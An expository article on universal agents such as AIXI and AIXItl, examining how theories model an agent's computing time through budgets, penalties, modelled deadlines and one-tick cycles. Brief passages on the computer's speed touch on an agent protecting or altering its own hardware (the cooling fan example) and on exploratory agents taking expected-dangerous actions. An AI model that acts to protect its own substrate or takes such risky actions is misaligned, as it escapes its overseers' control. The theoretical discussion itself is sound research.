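# Resource-bounded universal agents and whether they model their own running time

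## Universal agents and the turn-based model they are defined in

A universal agent is a mathematical design for an agent that does well in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one it faces. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions when the odds are known, and Solomonoff's theory predicts data from an unknown source by giving more weight to simpler explanations. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still presents AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

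No computer can run AIXI. Designs meant to run on a real machine have to limit computation, and AIXItl, the speed prior and the Gödel machine do so in quite different ways. But a real machine also takes time to compute, and the world usually keeps changing in the meantime. Whether a theory of universal agents can account for this depends largely on how it models the interaction between agent and environment.

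### The cycle, the policy and the program

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the interaction between agent and environment as a series of numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

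Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape. In every cycle, the agent writes an action, then the environment reads it and writes a percept, then the agent reads the percept. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so the environment does nothing until the agent has written its action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of interaction turn-based. They point out that it works well for board games but poorly for robots, because a robot's surroundings keep changing while its computer selects an action.

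A policy is a rule that maps every history to the next action. An agent program is code that implements a policy on a particular machine, where it takes a definite number of ticks, or elementary operations, to produce each action. Many programs can implement the same policy. For example, a chess program that looks up its move in a huge table and one that searches for an hour have the same policy if they make the same move in every position, and they are then indistinguishable in the turn-based protocol.

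The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon, the number of cycles it looks ahead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, from 2025, generalizes AIXI to other utility functions over histories, but sums of rewards remain the standard case. The choice of horizon can determine whether the agent earns any reward at all. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn a holiday of *l* days, with one unit of reward per day, by first working for √*l* days without reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 cycles does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the optimal working time, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. One common remedy is to discount later rewards. Another is to fix a large finite lifetime, as the simplest version of AIXI does.

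### Weighing environments by the length of their programs

The agent does not know its environment, so it needs an initial degree of belief in each candidate. Under the universal prior, every program *q* that turns actions into percepts is a possible environment with weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight.

The real prior covers infinitely many programs, but two can show how it works. Suppose the agent can go left or right. Under program A, which is 10 bits long, going left always gives a reward of 0.5 and going right gives none. Under program B, which is 12 bits long, going left also gives 0.5, but going right gives 1. The programs' weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one.

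If only one cycle remains, left yields 0.5 and right yields 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so the agent goes left. With *n* cycles remaining, it can also try right once and then decide. If B is the true environment, it keeps going right and earns *n*. If A is the true environment, it earns nothing in the first cycle and 0.5 in each of the others. The expected total is 0.2*n* + 0.8 × 0.5(*n* − 1), or 0.6*n* − 0.4, against 0.5*n* for always going left. The two plans tie at four cycles, and trying right is better from five cycles on (2.6 against 2.5 at five). Trying right once is enough to identify the environment, because the resulting percept rules out the program that predicted a different reward. Going left teaches the agent nothing, since both programs predict the same percept.

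### AIXI's formula

AIXI does this calculation with all programs at once. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action in cycle *k* in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

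The last sum takes one complete course of events, from cycle 1 to cycle *m*, and adds up the weights of all programs *q* that output exactly these percepts when *U* runs them on exactly these actions. The percepts before cycle *k* have already happened, so programs that contradict them contribute nothing, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. The square bracket is the reward still to come in that course of events. The alternating sums and maxima to its left represent the planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each maximum picks the best action for that cycle. They have to alternate in chronological order because the agent can base each later action on the percepts it has received by then. Finally, "arg max" selects the first action of the best plan. The agent outputs it, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation with the longer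 history.

Evaluating the last sum requires knowing what every program outputs. Some programs run forever without writing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow, so AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter notes that an algorithm can still approximate it by producing successive outputs that eventually settle on the right action, though one never knows whether they have settled. Functions that can be approximated this way are called limit computable.

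Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this was somewhat too hopeful. By default, AIXI is not even limit computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and although it does not matter which one the agent takes, no approximation can establish that they are tied. Second, with an infinite horizon, the original definition of value counts only futures in which percepts never stop. But if the agent may take an action whose value is within some small ε of the best, and value is defined recursively from one cycle to the next, the agent is limit computable.

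### What the optimality results claim

AIXI maximizes expected reward under the universal prior by definition, but this does not guarantee that it does well in the environment it actually meets. Hutter considers two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. The action that leads to full reward in one environment leads to none in the other, so an agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot do well in both. No agent can therefore come close to the best possible reward in every computable environment, and theorems about AIXI's performance can only establish weaker guarantees.

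In his 2012 survey, Hutter lists the results proved by then. AIXI learns to predict its environment correctly. It is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A variant is self-optimizing in suitably restricted classes of environments, meaning that its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound of machine intelligence in this sense.

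A weakness here is that the universal prior is not unique. It depends on program length, which depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many such machines. On another machine, B might take 10 bits and A 12. B would then have weight 0.8, and the agent would go right even with a single cycle left. In pure prediction, changing the machine does little harm because it alters the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that agents have no comparable guarantee against a bad choice of machine.

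Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, even a poor one. They define an environment that behaves like the universal mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows this policy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a very large weight. While AIXI follows the policy, its percepts are consistent with this environment, so it never gathers evidence against it. AIXI departs from the policy only if the expected reward for following it is almost zero. It follows that AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure of another, and that for some machine even the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Pareto optimality is an even weaker criterion, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class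 of all computable environments.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But Leike and Hutter remark that BayesExp, another agent that explores more, must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI's optimality is relative to a chosen prior, but I would not call it empty on these grounds.

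### Where time is missing

All these results, and the objections to them, concern policies. None involves ticks, because in the formula *U* runs the environment program *q* only on the actions *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>*m*</sub>, which are listed in order but without their times. Whether the agent in the example computes for a second or a century before it goes right, *q* receives the same input and returns the same percept, so the delay cannot affect the environment. Under the universal prior, an environment's own running time doesn't affect its weight either. If B needed a million ticks for each percept and A needed ten, their weights would still be 1/4096 and 1/1024. A prior that penalizes slow programs would change this.

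In a sense, a class containing all computable environments includes worlds that keep changing while the agent computes. For a given deterministic agent program, the history determines how long the program takes to choose each action. A computable world combined with these delays therefore responds to any sequence of actions in a definite way, and some *q* reproduces that response. But the delays are specific to that program. The formula uses the same *q* to compare all policies, although a faster or slower agent program would have faced a different environment.

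Ramstedt and Pal proved a similar result for a fixed delay. They let the world advance exactly one time step while the agent selects its action, and showed that a turn-based environment can reproduce this if its state also stores the agent's previous action. In their experiments, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for learning continuous control, did worse in such environments than in ordinary turn-based ones. Their model assumes a one-step delay, so an agent program that needs more time has to be split into stages before the model applies to it.

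AIXI's theory measures time in interaction cycles. Hutter calls an agent universally optimal if no program can learn significantly faster, as measured in these cycles. In his example of a robot that runs out of battery before it learns to recharge, the environment program can drain the battery a little with every cycle, but not with every tick of the robot's computer. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) contains the objection that a measure of intelligence for practical use has to include the computing time of both agent and environment.

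Hutter left computing time out of his theory on purpose, and he illustrates the decision with a code-breaking task. RSA encrypts a message with a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Suppose AIXI receives the public number and an encrypted message, and has to recover the original. The rule is to find the two primes and then decrypt. This takes few bits to specify, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. But to carry it out, AIXI must factor the public number, and the algorithm for that is extremely slow. Hutter says the theory deals only with how many cycles an agent needs to learn. He counts "this separation of data efficiency from computation time efficiency" among the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. He adds that computing time does matter in the real world, and says this is why he invented AIXItl.

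## Three ways a theory can treat an agent's computing time

A theory can limit how long an agent computes without letting any time pass in the world it describes. AIXItl, for instance, does this by giving its candidate programs a time limit. The term "time step", which much of the literature uses for an interaction cycle, tends to hide the difference between computing time and time in the environment. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses "interaction step" instead, to avoid confusion with the steps of a computation.

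### The door example

An agent stands in front of a door, and at tick 0 a puzzle appears on it. The agent may answer once. If the answer is right and the door has not yet locked, the door opens and the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. An answer given after *k* ticks of thought is right with probability

$$P(k)=\min\left(1,\;0.2+\frac{k}{1000}\right)$$

An immediate guess is therefore right one time in five, and after 800 ticks the agent is certain of its answer. The door locks at tick 1,000 in one version and at tick 500 in the other. An answer that arrives exactly when the door locks still counts.

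If the door locks at tick 1,000, the agent should think for 800 ticks. It then succeeds with certainty, and thinking for up to 200 more ticks does no harm. If the door locks at tick 500, the agent should think for exactly 500 ticks, which gives it a 0.7 chance of success. Each tick of thought up to that deadline adds 0.001 to the chance, and one tick more reduces it to zero. An agent program that always thinks for 800 ticks therefore always gets through the door that locks at tick 1,000 and never through the one that locks at tick 500.

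The turn-based protocol removes this difference. The agent receives the puzzle in a percept and gives the answer as its next action. The environment does not change in between, so whether the door opens cannot depend on how long the agent took. Both versions therefore become the same environment, in which the door opens if the answer is right. Every program that computes for at least 800 ticks is optimal there, including one so slow that both real doors would have locked before it answered.

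Letting the door lock after a certain number of cycles doesn't help, because the agent does all its thinking between one percept and the next action. Its answer comes in the first cycle after the puzzle, however long the thinking took.

### Budget, price and event

Suppose two agent programs implement the same policy, but one is faster. How the theory treats computing time determines what this difference can affect.

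An external budget is a limit of *t* ticks that the designer fixes. The theory admits only programs that stay within the limit, or cuts off those that exceed it. Percepts depend only on the agent's actions, and the score depends only on the percepts. Two programs with the same policy therefore receive the same percepts and score as long as both stay within the limit, even if one uses a single tick and the other uses all *t*. For both doors, the best possible answer to the puzzle is right with probability 0.5 under a budget of 300 ticks and certain to be right under a budget of 800 or more. A designer who knows that the real door locks at tick 500 can obtain ideal behaviour by setting *t* to 500, but the deadline is then only in the designer's choice of *t*, not in the modelled world.

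A theory can penalize computing time by letting it lower a score or a weight, while percepts still depend only on actions. If two programs have the same policy, the faster one receives the same percepts and may get a higher score. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace both penalties and limits on computation back to game theory. Ariel Rubinstein penalized players for computation, while Abraham Neyman limited their memory by modeling them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. In the version with penalties that Halpern and colleagues review, the agent chooses a Turing machine, and its utility depends on the machine's running time as well as its output. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that an agent may then prefer a fast machine to a slow one with the same output, or even to a slow one with a better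 output. A theory can also penalize the environment's computing time, as the speed prior does by giving less weight to environments that take long to compute.

A constant penalty per tick is a poor substitute for a deadline. If each tick lowers the score by *c*, the expected score after *k* ticks is 0.2 + *k*(0.001 − *c*) for *k* up to 800. The agent should think for 800 ticks if *c* is below 0.001 and answer at once if it is above. No constant penalty makes 500 ticks the single best choice.

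A time penalty that jumps at a set point can act as a deadline. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) considers an agent that has to decide whether a number is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and saying "pass" is worth 1, but a program that needs more than 2<sup>20</sup> steps loses 10. A late correct answer is therefore worth nothing, so passing in time is better. Halpern and Pass suggest thinking of the 2<sup>20</sup> steps as a hard deadline. In the door example, a penalty of 1 on every answer after tick 500 makes 500 ticks the best thinking time. However, the door never locks in this model, so a late answer still opens it and the agent only incurs the penalty. If delay had another effect, such as a guard who arrives at tick 400 and distracts the agent, the designer would have to work out how much harm that does and add it to the penalty.

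A theory models computation as an event when it makes the agent's percepts depend on how long the computation takes. The state of the world after an action depends on the previous state, the action and the number of ticks that passed before the action. If two programs have the same policy, the slower one may find a door locked that the faster one would have found open. The score doesn't have to include ticks, because the delay already changes what happens.

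The table compares these treatments for an agent facing a real door that locks at tick 500. Where several thinking times are equally good in theory, the last column assumes the agent thinks for at least 800 ticks.

| Treatment | Best thinking time in theory | Predicted chance of success | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, no limit | 800 ticks or more | 1 | 0 |
| External budget of 300 ticks | 300 ticks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
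| External budget of 1,000 ticks | 800 to 1,000 ticks | 1 | 0 |
| Price of 0.0005 per tick | 800 ticks | 1 | 0 |
| Charge of 1 after tick 500 | 500 ticks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Modelled event | 500 ticks | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A limit on computing time or a penalty for using it can produce the right behaviour only if the designer already knows the deadline and sets the limit or penalty to match.

### Four questions

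Four questions help to place a theory:

1. Does the world change while the agent computes?
2. Does the optimality criterion count that change?
3. Does the agent's own model of the world represent it?
4. Is the machine that runs the agent part of the modelled world, so that its speed could change?

If a theory treats computing time as an external budget or a penalty, the world does not change while the agent computes, so there is no change to count or represent. A penalty depends on the number of ticks, but not on anything that happens during them. If the theory models computation as an event, the world does change during it, and the other three questions remain open.

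A theory can describe a change in the environment and still use an optimality criterion that ignores it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it started deliberating. They give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. At the early-locking door, a program that thinks for 800 ticks is calculatively rational but never gets through. Russell and Subramanian also note that a deadline is mainly a matter of utility and only partly one of the environment. If answers earned a reward only after tick 500, that tick would mark the start of the time for answering instead of the end.

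A criterion can count an agent's computing time even if the agent never reasons about time. Someone who knows that the door locks at tick 500 can install a program that works on the puzzle for 500 ticks and then answers. The program needs no clock and no concept of a door, and it is still optimal when the criterion counts the delay. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, whose program may represent it but doesn't have to.

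A robot experiment shows the same separation in practice. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, changed the order of steps in SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how good each action is. Ordinary SARSA observes, chooses an action, learns from the previous step and then acts. The reactive version acts as soon as it has chosen and learns afterwards. In turn-based tasks, the two versions learn the same policy. In the robot experiment, an arm descended towards an egg and a person pressed a button to stop it. With an extra 50 milliseconds added to the learning step, ordinary SARSA broke more than four times as many eggs as the reactive version. Neither version represents how long its own learning step takes. The reactive version broke fewer eggs because its designers accounted for that time when they ordered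 the steps.

Language models that reason at length before they act can perform poorly when nobody accounts for their computing time. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such models in three simple games that kept running while the models reasoned. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one after another, because generation time is nearly proportional to the number of tokens. When the games advanced every 4,000 tokens instead of every 32,000, the average score of agents that planned without interruption fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In one game of Snake, the snake hit a wall because the agent followed a plan made for a position the snake had already left.

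Training can fix much of this. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that waited for its moves. It lost at least 97% of its reward when they tested it in real time and shortened the interval between updates from 400 tokens to 50. Training on real-time games instead raised its reward in Snake from 0.02 to 0.55 at the shortest interval. The model adapted to delay even though it received no new observations while reasoning. The scores cannot show whether it formed an internal estimate of elapsed time.

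Schneider and colleagues also tried an external budget, which cut off the model's reasoning at the number of tokens available before the next update. This agent lost 43% of its reward on familiar tasks when the interval between updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50, while their full method lost 18%. The full method lets the agent reason through several updates when waiting does little harm. But it also supplies new observations during the reasoning and gradually increases the time pressure in training, so the fixed budget may not explain the whole gap.

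An agent can benefit from representing time, but doing so also uses time. Suppose the agent can read on the door when it will lock, but needs 50 ticks to decide how long to think. At the early-locking door, it has 450 ticks left for the puzzle and a 0.65 chance of success. At the late-locking door, it answers at tick 850 and is certain to succeed. If both doors are equally likely, its average chance of success is 0.825, compared with 0.7 for the program that always thinks for 500 ticks. If the door always locks at tick 500, the simpler program does better.

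The remaining question is whether the world can change the speed of the agent's computer. A deadline in ticks depends on that speed. If the computer ran twice as fast, a door that locks at tick 500 would lock at tick 1,000, so the two versions of the example could be the same room with different computers. If the computer overheated and ran at half speed, the door would lock at tick 250, and the best possible chance would fall to 0.45. A theory may let the world change during computation and still assume that nothing in the world can alter the computer's speed, in which case the agent has no reason to protect its cooling fan. Orseau and Ring remark in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI and AIXItl, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control such effects on the device that computes them.

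### Cycles of one tick

One construction seems to cross the boundary between the turn-based protocol and a modelled event. A coarse form of it appears in the experiments with language models, where the game advances at fixed intervals and the program running it inserts a default action if the agent has none ready. In the Snake game of Wen and colleagues, the default is to keep moving in the same direction. Schneider and colleagues point out that if the interval is long enough for the agent always to finish, the game is turn-based again.

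At the other extreme, the interval can be a single tick. In every cycle, the agent's machine performs one elementary operation and outputs an action, using the default action until the program has finished. Russell and Subramanian's machine model works in much this way. The environment still waits for an action in every cycle, as the turn-based protocol requires, but never for longer than a tick.

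In the door example, the natural default is "wait". An agent that thinks for 500 ticks outputs "wait" 500 times and then its answer. The environment program can count the waits and lock the door after the 500th, so an agent that needs 800 ticks answers too late. The best thinking time is again 500 ticks, and the lock is now part of an ordinary environment program. Similarly, an environment program can drain the robot's battery in Hutter's example a little with every tick of thought.

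Delay matters here because each wait is an action, so the slower of two programs waits more times and therefore has a different policy. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers propose a similar arrangement in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. Agent and environment both produce an output in every cycle, and during a long calculation the agent repeats its last output or gives a preliminary one. They distinguish an agent that finds better actions from one that finds the same action more quickly. They argue that the second improvement doesn't count in Hutter's protocol, because time passes for agent and environment as if they were in different universes.

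The construction also allows environments that wait for the agent. In chess without a clock, for example, the environment can leave the board unchanged whenever it receives "wait". Ramstedt and Pal proved a related result, that their own real-time framework can reproduce any turn-based environment if the state also records whose turn it is and the environment advances only at every other step.

The choice of default, the action taken while the agent computes, matters. Waiting at the door is harmless until the lock closes, but a snake that keeps moving may die. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj et al., 2024) separates two losses that add to the ordinary loss from learning. The first comes from relying on the default. If the world advances ten steps while an agent computes one action, nine of every ten steps use the default,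 and if the default is bad, this loss continues at the same rate no matter how much the agent learns. The second arises because the computed action responds to a situation that is ten steps old. This loss disappears in a deterministic world, since an agent that knows the world can predict the situation in which its action will take effect.

Riemer and colleagues remove most of the inaction by running several copies of the agent's calculation in parallel, each started a little after the last, so that some copy has an action ready at every step. Each action is still based on an old observation. Neither inaction nor old observations hurt the agent in the door example, because waiting is safe and the puzzle never changes. Thinking time matters there only because of the deadline.

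All this works only if the agent program runs one tick per cycle, and shortening the cycles does not ensure that. AIXI's formula puts no limit on the calculation behind an action. If the puzzle is pure calculation, such as factoring a number, and AIXI has already learned the rule, it outputs the correct answer in the first cycle after the puzzle appears, however short the cycles are. Its calculation uses none of the time before the door locks. Similarly, a machine that secretly runs ten ticks per cycle has 5,000 ticks before the early lock and can easily solve the puzzle.

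The missing condition is that the agent's machine may carry out only one operation per cycle, must keep any intermediate results in memory, and must output whatever action it has at the end of the cycle. A single operation cannot evaluate AIXI's formula, so the agent cannot follow AIXI's policy, and a claim of optimality has to compare programs for a particular machine. One-tick cycles make computation a modelled event only under this restriction; otherwise they just give an instantaneous agent more frequent turns. The restriction also removes the separation of learning speed from computing speed, which Hutter valued in his theory, because the number of cycles an agent needs to learn now includes every tick it spends computing.

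This scheme can represent a change in the machine's speed indirectly. If the agent switches off its cooling fan, the environment program can advance the world by two steps per tick instead of one, which has the same effect as halving the computer's speed. But the environment receives only the agent's outputs. It gets the same "wait" whether the current operation is easy or overheats the chip, and it cannot access the memory that holds the agent's half-finished answer. To represent an operation's effect on the chip or the contents of that memory, a theory has to let the environment itself compute the agent, as Orseau and Ring do.

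## AIXItl: a fixed time budget for every cycle

AIXItl is Hutter's attempt to keep as much of AIXI as possible in an agent that always finishes its calculation. Its two main settings are *t*, a limit on ticks per cycle, and *l*, a limit on program length in bits. Ideally, the agent would need at most *t* ticks per cycle and do at least as well as every other agent program with the same time limit. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first report on the subject, Hutter says that such an agent may not exist, just as no probability distribution computable within a time limit is universal for all distributions computable within the same limit. He therefore settled for an agent that needs a fixed multiple of *t* ticks per cycle.

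In each cycle, the agent runs every program of up to *l* bits for *t* ticks and uses the best output. There are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> such programs, so it needs about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* ticks. Hutter likens this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. Recognizing which program has produced the best action is harder than running the programs.

### Limiting the environments

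A simpler approach would keep AIXI's formula but restrict its last sum to environment programs of at most *l* bits that need at most *t* ticks per percept. Hutter worked out this time-limited prior before he rejected it. It approaches the universal prior as both limits grow. It suits tasks whose environments are easy to compute, such as finding the minimum of a simple function or classifying objects. However, an opponent in a strategy game or the chemistry of biological molecules may be very hard to compute.

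The main weakness is the planning. Suppose the agent has two actions, receives one of two percepts and looks 20 cycles ahead. It then has to run every admitted environment program on 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of actions and percepts. An agent that already knew the true environment and planned by brute force would run only one program on them, so the first agent takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long. This compares the agent only with brute-force planners, although it looks like the result Hutter wanted. In chess, a planner that examines every sequence of moves plays very poorly if it has only a reasonable amount of time, so a guarantee of beating it when given 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long is worth little.

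Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that time-limited priors suit sequence prediction. Most of the computation needed to predict the next symbol goes into calculating its odds, so limiting the model's time also limits the predictor's. An agent must also plan, and a good agent program may find its action through a shortcut that takes far less time than simulating the environment. A time-limited prior cannot account for such a program, because it limits the environments' computation and leaves the agent's planning method fixed.

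### Programs that rate their own actions

AIXItl applies both limits to agent programs instead. In every cycle, each candidate program outputs an action together with a claim, a number that estimates how much reward the program will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. A program that always claimed a million would win every time, so Hutter admits only valid approximations. A program *p* is a valid approximation if, after every possible history *h*, its claim *w* is no higher than the reward it would really obtain on average under the universal prior:

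$$w_p(h)\;\le\;V_p(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,R_{pq}(h)$$

Here *R*<sub>*pq*</sub>(*h*) is the reward that *p* would collect in the remaining cycles if *q* were the environment. The weights are not rescaled to add up to one, because rescaling would not change which program has the higher value.

No algorithm can compute *V* exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. Under AIXItl's assumption that rewards are never negative, running more environment programs, or running them for longer, can only increase the sum. A program may stop at any point and output the sum it has found so far as its estimate. Such a program is easy to prove valid because its validity follows from how it calculates the estimate.

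To illustrate this, suppose programs A and B from the first section are the only two environments and one cycle remains. In units of 1/4096, A has weight 4 and B has weight 1. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 in both, so its value is 2.5. Going right gives 1 in B and 0 in A, so its value is 1. An agent program that has only had time to run A may claim 2 for going left. If it also runs B, it may claim 2.5.

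Now suppose that A needs more than *t* ticks to output a percept. An agent program that simulates environments can then run only B, so it can claim only 1 for going right and 0.5 for going left. If all candidates work like this, AIXItl goes right, although AIXI would go left. But another agent program may contain a faster method of finding what A would output. If there is a proof that this method is correct, the program can claim 2.5 for going left without running A. Hutter mentions this possibility as an advantage of working with proofs. Under a time-limited prior, A would be excluded, and a faster environment program with the same output would get a smaller weight because it is longer.

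### The algorithm

AIXItl needs a third limit, *L*, on the length of proofs in bits. It does the following before the first cycle:

1. It writes down every binary string of length *L* and checks whether the string encodes a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds such a proof.
2. It discards all programs longer than *l* bits.
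3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not output an action and a claim within *t* ticks in some cycle, the timer stops it and enters a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.

In every cycle, it then continues as follows:

4. It runs all remaining programs on the history so far.
5. It selects the program with the highest claim and outputs that program's action.
6. It receives a percept and returns to step 4.

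All candidates keep their work tapes from one cycle to the next, so they can reuse earlier calculations. Hutter considers this essential and doubts that any practically interesting AI system starts afresh in every cycle. The candidates also receive the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones they proposed. A program that has lost every cycle so far can therefore still win the next one.

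Hutter sees a resemblance between AIXItl and human thinking, in which a person considers several reactions, estimates their consequences in the time available and picks the best. In his view, AIXItl's blind search through all proofs and programs is inferior only because it needs more computing time, and the resulting actions are no worse.

### The theorem and its costs

Hutter calls one program effectively at least as intelligent as another if it claims at least as much reward in every cycle and after every history. His theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every agent program that is at most *l* bits long, needs at most *t* ticks per cycle, and has a proof of validity of at most *L* bits. This holds because the setup keeps every such program, and AIXItl adopts the highest claim among the programs kept.

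This order compares claims, whereas AIXI's optimality concerns expected reward. The difference matters even if the environment waits for the agent. Suppose program P has found a two-cycle plan and validly claims 0.9 in the first cycle. In the second, P still outputs the right action but cannot finish justifying it within *t* ticks, so it claims 0. Another program, which claims 0.1, takes over and abandons the plan. AIXItl's claim was at least as high as P's in both cycles, as the theorem requires. Yet P on its own would have obtained 0.9 on average, and AIXItl may obtain only 0.1. This can happen because validity limits how high a claim can be but doesn't require a program to repeat a high claim that is still justified.

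AIXItl is also less closely related to AIXI than it first seemed. Hutter's 2000 paper stated that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as the limits on time and length grow, but in 2003 he wrote only that he expects it to converge "in some sense". The caution is justified, because Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI is not limit computable by default. AIXItl is computable for any fixed limits, so its actions cannot always settle on AIXI's as the limits grow. For example, if two actions are tied, it may alternate between them forever.

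The theorem also bounds the size of AIXItl's own code and its computation time per cycle. The code size is of order log(*l* · *t* · *L*), which is very small because the code is the same for all limits and only has to contain the three numbers. The time per cycle is of order 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t*, since up to 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs run for up to *t* ticks each.

The third computational requirement is the setup time, for which two different bounds have been published. Hutter gives *L*² · 2<sup>*L*</sup> in both 2000 and 2003, because there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> strings to check and each check takes time of order *L*². Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the square arises because each formula in a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas, so the checker may have to search through the proof again for every formula. Schmidhuber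 (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives *L* · 2<sup>*L*</sup> without a derivation, so Hutter's bound is better supported. For *L* = 100, the bounds are about 1.3 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>32</sup> ticks, ignoring constant factors, and no computer could carry out either. Real proofs would be much longer, since a proof about a program has to include the program. Hutter concedes that the setup typically takes far longer than all later cycles together, unless the agent lives for an unreasonably large number of them.

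### A door that does not wait

Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the puzzle at the door and outputs its answer and a valid claim at tick 800. A real program would need more than 20 bits, but a small size keeps the numbers manageable. With *l* = 20 and *t* = 800, AIXItl dominates this program in Hutter's sense, but it needs up to 2<sup>20</sup> × 800 ticks, or about 839 million, to choose its own action. If the door locks at tick 1,000, the dominated program always gets through and AIXItl does not.

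The figure of 839 million is an upper bound, because many of the roughly one million candidates will fail the proof check. But even if only two pass and both use their full time, AIXItl answers at tick 1,600, which is too late. Lowering *t* does not help much, because if all the candidates passed, running each for a single tick would take over a million ticks.

This is consistent with the theorem. Claims refer to environments under the universal prior, where percepts depend only on actions, and in those environments AIXItl's claim is at least as high as the 20-bit program's. However, a higher claim does not imply a better result at a door that locks while AIXItl computes.

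The theorem does apply if the environment waits, as in a board game without a clock. It also applies if AIXItl runs on a computer faster by the overhead factor, here about a million. AIXItl then completes its 839 million ticks in the time its competitor needs for 800, and both answer before the door locks. A million processors working in parallel would have a similar effect. But this compares AIXItl on a fast machine with programs on a slow one. On the fast machine, a 20-bit program could also compute for 839 million ticks, and the theorem does not cover programs that run that long. Each additional bit in *l* also doubles the speed AIXItl needs.

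The guarantee does not carry over if AIXItl, its competitors and the environment share one clock and their machines are equally fast. AIXItl is not among the programs it dominates, because its computing time exceeds *t*. Its code may well be shorter than *l* bits, since its size grows only with the logarithm of the limits. Raising the time limit to *T* = 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* would include the original AIXItl, but the new AIXItl would need about 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *T* ticks and exceed its own limit. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing programs on the same machine and counting their running time.

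The designer sets the limit *t* from outside the agent and has to match it to the deadline. If the door locks at tick 500 and *t* is 800, AIXItl may answer too late even on hardware that is faster by the overhead factor, because it waits for slower candidates before it compares claims. It cannot learn to answer sooner after such a failure, because its environment programs never receive the number of ticks.

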